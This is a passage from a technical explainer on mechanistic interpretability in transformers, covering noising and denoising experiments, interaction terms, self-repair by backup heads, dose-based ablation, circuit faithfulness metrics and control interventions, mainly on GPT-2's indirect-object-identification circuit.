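The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The treatment was changing "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. To measure the indirect effect, the experiments kept "she" in the sentence but gave one head the attention weights it would have had with "he". This changes which tokens the head attends to, but its value vectors still come from the original sentence, so the experiment is narrower than patching the head's whole output.

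In GPT-2 small, the heads with large indirect effects were concentrated in the middle layers. Changing ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six of them came from layers 4 and 5. A model with random weights had no such concentration. The other 134 heads may still have mattered, since many heads reduced the effect and could have cancelled the contributions of others. The total effect was small, at 0.25 after Vig and colleagues discarded sentences with negative or weak effects, and 0.115 without this filter.

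Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the effects of changing each component separately with the effect of changing them all at once. For heads, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. For individual neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons strengthen one another's effects, but much of the gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes in the odds. If ten neurons each double the odds, each has an effect of 1, for a sum of 10. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, an effect of 1,023, even though no neuron changes what another does. If the effects were measured as changes in logit difference, the ten separate effects would add up to the joint effect.

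In a linear model, the total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the natural indirect effect. GPT-2 is not linear, but Vig and colleagues found that the two effects nearly added up to the total for its heads. They showed that this follows from a no-interaction condition, under which changing the head has the same effect whichever version of the sentence the rest of the model processes. In patching terms, the condition requires noising and denoising to give the same result.

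They then checked the condition by plotting one side of the equation against the other for every head and sentence. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, so the condition held well on average. But the $R^2$ was 0.78, so about a fifth of the variation was unexplained, and the condition could still fail for a particular head and sentence.

### The decomposition from four runs

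Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined what happens without this condition. Write $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted prompt, $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ for the head's outputs on them, and $Y$ for the logit difference. Their decomposition uses four runs:

| Run | Prompt | Head's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | $Y(a)$ |
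| Noised | Clean | Corrupted | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean | $Y(a', M(a))$ |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | $Y(a')$ |

The total effect (TE) is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

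The pure direct effect (PDE) is what remains of the gap when the rest of the model reads the clean prompt but the head keeps its corrupted output:

$$\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

The difference between the noising and denoising effects is the interaction (INT):

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Substituting these definitions gives two identities:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

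$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

The recovery score from a denoising experiment is therefore PIE/TE, and the share lost in a noising experiment is NIE/TE. Measuring the interaction for every head in GPT-2 small takes the clean and corrupted runs plus two more for each head, or 290 runs per pair of prompts, compared with 146 for noising alone.

The names vary between papers. Pearl and Vig et al. use "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the quantity that Vaidyanathan et al. call the PIE. Vaidyanathan et al. take their names from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who followed Robins and Greenland. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash by calling the two versions the "pure" and "total" natural indirect effects. A reader who sees "NIE" in a paper on attention heads has to check whether the experimenters patched the clean run or the corrupted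 one.

The OR and AND circuits described earlier show how the terms behave. In the table, head A is the mediator, and there is an additional circuit in which A and B each contribute half of the output.

| Circuit | Clean | A noised | A denoised | Corrupted | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
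| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, head A and the rest of the circuit can each produce the whole effect, so adding PIE and PDE counts it twice. The interaction of −1 corrects for this. In the AND circuit, neither head A nor the rest of the circuit has any effect alone, so the total effect is all interaction. Pearl's patient, who needs both the drug and the aspirin, is an example of the AND case.

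Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use two diseases to compare a positive interaction with pure mediation. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, which makes this an interaction. High doses of radiation damage the gonads, and the damage remains and causes infertility even after the radiation has ended, so this is a pure indirect effect.

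The formula for INT is symmetric between the head and the rest of the model. INT can measure how the head's effect changes with the prompt given to the rest of the model or, as in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, how the treatment's effect changes when the mediator moves to its new value. A large interaction is therefore a property of the head and the rest of the model together.

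Mean ablation doesn't fit this scheme, because PIE and INT are defined only for outputs the head produces on one of the two prompts, and neither prompt produces the average. Mean ablation is closer to Pearl's prescribed dose of aspirin. If an experimenter fixes the head at the same average $m$ in both the clean and corrupted runs, the remaining gap $Y(a, m) - Y(a', m)$ is a controlled direct effect. Ablating the head only in the clean run shows how much the logit difference depends on the head's clean output, but not how much of the gap between the prompts passes through the head.

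### How the residual stream creates interaction

Every attention head in a transformer has a bypass. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers past the head, and the other heads in the same layer add their own outputs. Write $h$ for the head's contribution on the clean prompt, $b$ for everything that bypasses it, and $h'$ and $b'$ for the corresponding values on the corrupted prompt. Later layers receive only the sum. If $f$ is the function that turns this sum into a logit difference, then

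$$\text{INT} = f(b + h) - f(b' + h) - f(b + h') + f(b' + h')$$

Suppose $f$ is affine, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant, $f(x) = c + w \cdot x$. Then $b$, $b'$, $h$ and $h'$ each appear in INT once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as do the constants. INT is therefore zero, however different the two prompts are.

Real transformers are not affine, because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, the MLPs apply a nonlinear function, and layer normalisation divides by the length of the vector. Suppose a later step multiplies a number from the head by one from the bypass. Both numbers are 0 on the corrupted prompt, and they are 2 and 3 on the clean prompt. The product is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the other three runs, so the head's PIE is 0 and its entire NIE of 6 is interaction.

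Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived a general formula for the size of the interaction. If $\delta_h = h - h'$ and $\delta_b = b - b'$, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_h^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_b$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, averaged over the region between the four runs. The second derivatives measure how curved $f$ is. If the curvature stays about the same, halving both differences cuts the interaction to roughly a quarter, while the PIE typically falls only by about half. Interaction therefore tends to matter less when the two prompts produce similar activations. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when only $\delta_h$ changes.

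The last layer offers another check, since $f$ should be less curved where only one MLP and the final normalisation come after the heads. The IOI circuit has three heads in that layer. Head 11.10 has an NIE of −0.828 and an interaction of just 0.021, and the interactions of 11.2 and 11.9 are even smaller.

INT measures departures from additivity, so it also depends on the outcome measure. A head with no interaction in logit difference will usually have some in odds or probability.

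In causal inference, a variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and around it is called a "recanting witness". When a human study has one, researchers can't recover the effect along the chosen path from ordinary experiments. Because of the residual stream, every attention head is a recanting witness. In a network, an experimenter can still compute all four runs exactly, but this does not remove the interaction from the NIE.

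Some artificial benchmarks hardly test for this problem. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that researchers can check their methods against a known answer. It stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, which prevents most interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models and found practically no interaction in 99 of them, for any component or pair of inputs. A method that does well on these compiled models may therefore do worse on a trained transformer.

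### What each ranking misses

To see how much interaction matters in a trained model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. The table gives some of the average effects in logits, with ranks from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
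|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
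| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the model. Its clean output raises the logit difference by 2.575 in a corrupted run, but replacing that output in a clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Noising head 9.6, another name mover, even strengthens the model's preference for the correct name. Ranking heads by NIE would therefore place 9.6 among the three most harmful heads. Ranking them by the absolute size of the NIE would place it ninth, but still with the wrong sign for a head that copies the correct name.

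Noising also understates the effects of the backup name movers. Four of them, which Wang and colleagues described as behaving like the main name movers, rank between 4 and 12 by PIE but between 15 and 128 by NIE. Three of the four would still make a shortlist of 26 heads, the size of the circuit, so the practical loss is smaller than this range suggests.

Denoising has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss heads that matter. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a PIE close to zero or slightly negative, and only 5.5 would make a shortlist of 26 by PIE, although all nine would make one by NIE. These heads help the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", but the corrupted prompt contains neither name, so restoring the heads' outputs there can't help the name movers copy "Mary". Restoring a name mover's output works because that output already contains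 the name.

The PIE also varied a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation was larger than its average. The averages are precise because they were taken over 1,000 pairs, but a result from a few prompts could be quite different.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared the two rankings across tasks and models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. It was 0.513 on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The correlation was lowest in larger models, falling to 0.15 in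 GPT-2 medium on IOI with unrelated names and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task.

The low correlations probably overstate the disagreement about important heads. A rank correlation weights every head equally, and most heads in these models have effects near zero, so their order is largely noise. This may also help explain why the correlation was only 0.603 on a gender-bias task, although Vig and colleagues found noising and denoising nearly equal. The two studies also changed different things, since Vig and colleagues patched attention weights.

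Even when the rankings agree closely, the shortlist can be incomplete. When the IOI corruption exchanged the two names, the interactions almost disappeared and the rankings nearly matched. But ranking by NIE left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second with unrelated names, so an experimenter who chose prompts to minimise interaction would have missed them.

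### Interaction as a diagnostic

Since neither ranking is complete, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction instead of trying to remove it. Ikram and VanderWeele make a similar case in medicine, where researchers often treat interaction as a nuisance even though it can reflect a real biological process.

In the IOI circuit, the signs of PIE and INT separate several kinds of head. The main name movers and most of their backups have a positive PIE and a negative INT, so their effect shrinks when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. The early heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, because their signal is useful only in the right context. The negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT, so they do somewhat less harm on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one.

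These patterns are easier to recognise when the heads' roles are already known. Wang and colleagues had labelled the heads by removing them in groups and studying what they attend to, and GPT-2 small has fairly distinct groups of heads for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions would be harder to interpret in a model that spreads the work over many heads. A head's score also doesn't show which components it interacts with, and a negative INT doesn't prove that the head is a backup for another.

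A large INT is still a useful warning about a single head. If noising and denoising give different results, a claim such as "this head accounts for 10% of the effect" is ambiguous unless the experimenter says which prompt the rest of the model was run on. If the interaction is small, one number is enough for that head and that set of prompts.

### Where steering fits

A head mediates an effect only if the prompt changes the head's output and that change affects the answer. Steering tests only the second link. In the drug example, giving patients a large dose of aspirin could show that aspirin affects recovery, but not that the drug works through aspirin, because the drug may barely change how much aspirin people take.

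The same argument can be put in numbers. Suppose the logit difference rises by $\beta$ for each unit that a head's output moves along a direction $\theta$. The natural difference between the prompts along this direction is

$$d = \theta \cdot (M(a) - M(a'))$$

If the response is linear, the indirect effect along $\theta$ is $\beta d$, while steering by an amount $s$ has an effect of $\beta s$. With $\beta = 0.5$, $d = 0.2$ and $s = 10$, steering changes the logit difference by 5, but the indirect effect along $\theta$ is only 0.1. A head whose output is the same on both prompts has no indirect effect, however strongly the model responds to steering it.

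The experimenter can find $d$ by recording the head's output on both prompts, which takes no intervention. Steering by the natural difference, as Sahin and colleagues did on average with $\alpha = 1$, gives a result closer to an indirect effect. The two links have to hold on the same prompt and along the same direction, so testing them separately can mislead. A probe might show that the prompt changes a head's output, and steering might show that the output affects the answer, but these could be true of different directions or different prompts.

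Patching tests both links at once and is also a special case of steering. Denoising adds the vector $M(a) - M(a')$ to the head's output in the corrupted run, which turns it into the clean output. Noising subtracts the same vector in the clean run. The vector is specific to each pair of prompts, and its length is how much the head's output naturally differs between them.

Interaction therefore affects steering too. For head 9.9, adding this vector on the corrupted prompts changes the logit difference by 2.575 on average, while subtracting it on the clean prompts changes it by only 0.294. The effect is almost nine times as large on the corrupted prompts, even though the edit is the same size. An experimenter who steered 9.9 only on clean prompts could easily mistake it for a minor head, although it has the largest PIE in the model.

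## Compensation and the testing of groups of heads

Ablating one head may have almost no effect because the model doesn't use it, but the same result can come from a head the model uses on every prompt, such as 9.9. Another head may supply the same information once the first is gone. A later component that was counteracting the head may also stop doing so. The final layer normalisation may rescale what remains. An ablation therefore measures the head's contribution minus the rest of the network's response, which researchers call self-repair.

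### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking that they had found every name mover. They ablated all three at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that write directly to the logits, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while two copied both names equally and two favoured the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the self-repair was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

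McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other factual prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution. The late MLPs, which lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

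Both studies used narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text, and then repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model did better without the head. They also found that the backup name movers copy names in general text with nothing ablated, so these heads are backups only on IOI sentences. As a possible explanation, they speculate that several heads can each do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. They note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

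### Calculating self-repair

The calculation compares what the head was writing towards the answer with what the model lost. Write DE for the head's direct effect, which is its direct logit attribution. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{LD} - \Delta \text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference directly. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text brings the direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit difference falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda use the logit of the correct token instead of a logit difference, but the arithmetic is the same.

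Self-repair can be positive even when every other component writes exactly what it wrote before. In the earlier example of layer normalisation, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowered the logit difference by only 0.27, because the scale ρ fell from 12 to 11. The formula therefore gives a self-repair of 0.23. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and the tokens where the head matters most. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme percentages to get it. The size of the effect also depends on the ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of such tokens when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% when it was replaced with the mean and 100% when it was replaced with zeros.

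Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that cancel some of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference, and a later neuron reacts to that output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure". They found that a few neurons accounted for much of this effect, and that these neurons differed between prompts.

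Because the formula starts from the direct effect, it is little use for heads that work through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads.

### Ablation, swapping and steering on one scale

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their account, the components that seem to compensate are already responding to the upstream signal before the ablation. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states of the model, so they varied the signal in steps.

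Their main task gives a model a statement and asks whether it is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one detail. Let $a$ be the activation of an upstream unit on the current prompt, and $a'$ its activation on the partner. Setting the unit to any value $v$ is then a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose $\lambda$ of +1 leaves the unit at its normal value $a$, −1 replaces that with the partner's value $a'$, and 0 sets it to the midpoint, which carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given. Adding $s$ to the unit gives $\lambda = 1 + 2s/(a - a')$, so strong steering toward $a'$ takes $\lambda$ well past −1.

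Zero and mean ablation fall on the same scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose their positions on it. The table shows two invented pairs of prompts for a unit whose average value over the dataset is 2.1.

| Unit set to | Dose when $a = 3$, $a' = 1$ | Dose when $a = 2.2$, $a' = 1.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | +1 | +1 |
| The dataset mean | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
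| Zero | −2 | −10 |

Zeroing the unit here inserts an exaggerated signal for "false" rather than deleting the signal for "true", and the exaggeration is greatest for the pair that the unit barely distinguishes. Mean ablation is safer but still uneven. Ahmad and colleagues calculated its doses for the name movers in GPT-2 small. The median dose was close to zero for both heads 9.6 and 9.9, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of prompt pairs for 9.6, compared with 8% for 9.9.

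They then held the upstream unit at a series of doses and measured the contribution of a downstream unit $r$. This is the amount by which the margin for the right verdict falls when $r$ takes its value from the partner prompt, with the upstream unit dosed in both runs. Between −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the upstream signal is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight.

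One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own term of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. Its contribution is therefore −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 after a full swap. If the line is right, the neuron responds to the upstream signal in the same way throughout, even though its contribution changes from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Comparing only the intact model with the full swap could make this change look like compensation.

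Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, the upstream units were one or two MLP neurons that carried just over half the effect on the verdict. Of 81 downstream directions (single neurons, or directions in the output of a head or MLP), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

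They also ran the experiment on the IOI task, dosing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Ten of the heads they tested lie in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of these responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two heads barely responded. The last, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also dosed 10.7, so it probably responds to the name movers mainly through 10.7.

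The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker than the evidence for a smooth, gradual response. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at held-out doses better than the fitted line did, and a quadratic curve did better still. The responses level off beyond −1, so the formula fails for strong steering and for many zero ablations like those in the table. The 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about networks in general, because the experimenters picked directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The IOI fits also depend heavily on the measurement from the intact model. Without it, two of the later heads no longer qualify, and head 8.10 does, even though it comes before the name movers and can't respond to them.

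### Standing opposition or a backup that switches on

A negative slope does not by itself show that a unit opposes the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.0 is one of the seven counterweights, but it is a name mover and normally raises the logit of the correct name. Its slope means only that it contributes more as heads 9.6 and 9.9 weaken. A head that contributed nothing at a dose of +1 and steadily more at lower doses would also have a negative slope, and it could fairly be called a "backup".

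Gong and colleagues start from that second picture. They prove that a head can be completely dormant in the intact model, and that its activation, gradient and ablation effect there can then all match those of an irrelevant head. Their method measures each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a random backup name mover above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, which damaged performance by a similar amount, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance.

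They also removed the name movers and froze the outputs of the heads they had identified at their original values. The margin fell sharply, so the change in those heads accounts for much of the repair. We still can't tell from a growing effect whether a head responds gradually or switches on at a threshold, because the method uses only two states.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues made a similar comparison with patching. The table lists their results for the six backup name movers after layer 9, beside the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured. The middle column shows how much each head's own noising effect changes when the name movers are ablated.

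| Backup head | Change in the head's effect (logits) | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to +0.24) | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.26 (from +0.05 to +0.31) | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | −0.012, not significant |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | 0.02 or less in size | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | 0.02 or less in size | −0.004, not significant |

One experiment replaced the outputs of all three name movers with those from a prompt with unrelated names, and the other intervened on two of them at varying strengths, but the same two heads responded most in both. Head 11.2 fits the standing-opposition account, because it works against the correct name in the intact model and supports it once the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 is closer to a dormant backup. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 behave much the same with or without the name movers, so I would not call them backups in this experiment, despite their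 label.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes. In GPT-2 XL, they zeroed the ten heads that did most to copy the correct name in IOI sentences, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and suppressed it less after the zeroing. Another 0.51 was the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the remainder came from normalisation. The 0.51 could also include reduced suppression, because the 0.32 covers only the suppression heads that they had identified.

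The balance depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of the heads' direct effect. The logit difference ended up 0.05 above its original value in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 below it in the 12-billion-parameter model. On an ordinary run, the suppression heads subtract 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so ablation can release much more suppression in the smaller model. On this task, a null result is therefore weaker evidence that a head contributes nothing in a small model than in a large one.

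### Two ways to test a set

If heads can compensate for one another, the experimenter has to test them as a set. The experimenter can ablate the set and check whether the behaviour disappears, or ablate everything else and check whether it remains. The second test measures faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour the set reproduces on its own. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads.

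A set can be faithful and still leave out backups. In an OR circuit, for example, either branch alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one has missed half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compares the two logit differences $F$:

$$\text{incompleteness} = \left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

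If the circuit lacks a backup, the full model's performance will drop less than the circuit's when the heads in $K$ are removed. The circuit found by Wang and colleagues closely matched the full model when $K$ was a random set or a whole group such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

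Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 from each of four models and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. In all four, whatever the search found had a faithfulness near zero. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

### Why single-head scores don't add up

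Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the IOI circuit both ways, noising whole groups of heads at every position on the same 1,000 prompt pairs they used for single heads.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If the circuit and the remaining heads acted independently, the damage from ablating both would be 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19 logits. The actual damage is about 2.5 logits less because of the cross-interaction between the two groups, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues report as −2.52.

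The figure for all 144 heads, 3.68, is the total effect. Only attention heads move information between positions, and both prompts end in the same word, so setting every head to its corrupted output gives the same logits as running the model on the corrupted prompt. Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 more, towards the wrong name. The other 118 heads still process the clean sentence, and although they help the model when the circuit is working, they favour "John" without it. Some of them may respond to "John" appearing twice, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

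Cross-interactions also occur between individual heads. Noising the S-inhibition head 8.6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and noising the negative name mover 10.7 alone raises it by 1.25. Noising both lowers it by about 0.6, although the separate effects add up to almost zero, because 10.7 reduces the logit difference by 0.62 rather than 1.25 once 8.6 is noised.

For a set $C$, the exact relation is

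$$\text{NIE}(C) = \sum_{i \in C} \text{NIE}(i) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \geq 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

where xINT($T$) is the part of the joint effect that appears only when all the heads in $T$ are ablated together. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million such terms. Adding up single-head effects leaves all of them out, and the error can go either way. Heads that pass a signal along a chain tend to have negative cross-interactions, because breaking the chain in two places does little more than breaking it once. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the earlier heads that feed the group were negative, so their summed scores count some of the same damage twice. Backups have positive cross-interactions with the heads they replace, and a sum understates what the group does.

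A particular grouping can be tested without computing the 67 million terms. For two groups, four runs are enough: one with both intact, one with only the first ablated, one with only the second ablated, and one with both ablated.

### How the ablation affects faithfulness

The table above implies a faithfulness of 61% for the IOI circuit, lower than the published 87%. Ablating the other 118 heads removed 1.44 logits of the 3.68-logit gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The two experiments used the same circuit heads but different replacement values and token positions.

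Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already shown how much such details matter. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure. On the IOI circuit, replacing outputs with resampled ones gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with means, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions outside the circuit. Cutting individual connections between components, instead of replacing whole outputs, gave much higher scores. Median faithfulness was well above 100% for the version that best matched the original hypothesis, which specified connections at specific positions. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average can be near 100% even when large errors in both directions cancel out.

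Miller and colleagues argue that part of this variation is legitimate, because the ablation helps to define the task. Their example is a small compiled transformer that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its heads uses token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling therefore preserves the position information, and the connection that carries it looks unnecessary. Zeroing destroys that information, so the same connection becomes essential. Three automated search methods seemed to make mistakes on this model because they used or approximated resampling, while the reference answer was based on zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used a reference based on the same ablation as the methods and had all three score connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

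### What the MIB benchmark measures

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reduces this freedom by fixing the prompts, the corrupted versions and the scoring. One of its two parts compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

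where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. This is the recovery score applied to a whole circuit.

A method could get a good score by choosing a convenient circuit size, so MIB measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. It then computes two scores. The first is the area under the curve of $f$, which is higher for circuits that perform well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. Leaving out heads such as the negative name movers can push $f$ above 1, which improves the first score and worsens the second.

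The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of connections did best overall. Patching each connection separately, which gives its exact individual effect, had the best result on the second score for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where a gradient method reached 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it treats each connection as independent of the others.

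Circuits built from whole components also scored poorly, partly because MIB counts all of a head's outgoing connections as part of the circuit when the head is included. A low score for a list of heads may therefore reflect how MIB measures circuit size.

MIB has no equivalent of the completeness test. A circuit that contains the name movers but none of the backup heads they keep dormant could score close to 1, because MIB's test never removes the name movers.

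## Control interventions and held-out data

Removing any five heads from a model usually lowers its performance a little. To credit particular heads with a behaviour, an experimenter has to show that removing them impairs that behaviour more than removing comparable heads does, and that it impairs that behaviour more than it impairs others. They also have to choose the heads using one set of prompts and measure their effect on another.

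### What each control rules out

A control repeats the experiment but replaces either the heads, the direction or the task. If the effect is just as large, the part that was replaced was not responsible for it.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random heads, same number | Changing any heads has this effect |
| Random heads from the same layers | The layers matter, and the choice of heads within them doesn't |
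| Random directions of the same length | Any push of this size has this effect |
| Reversed sign | The push disrupts the model whichever way it points |
| Directions shuffled among the heads | Pushing these heads hard is enough, whatever the direction |
| Directions built from shuffled labels | The method of building a direction creates the effect without the property |
| Unrelated task | The intervention damages the model in general |

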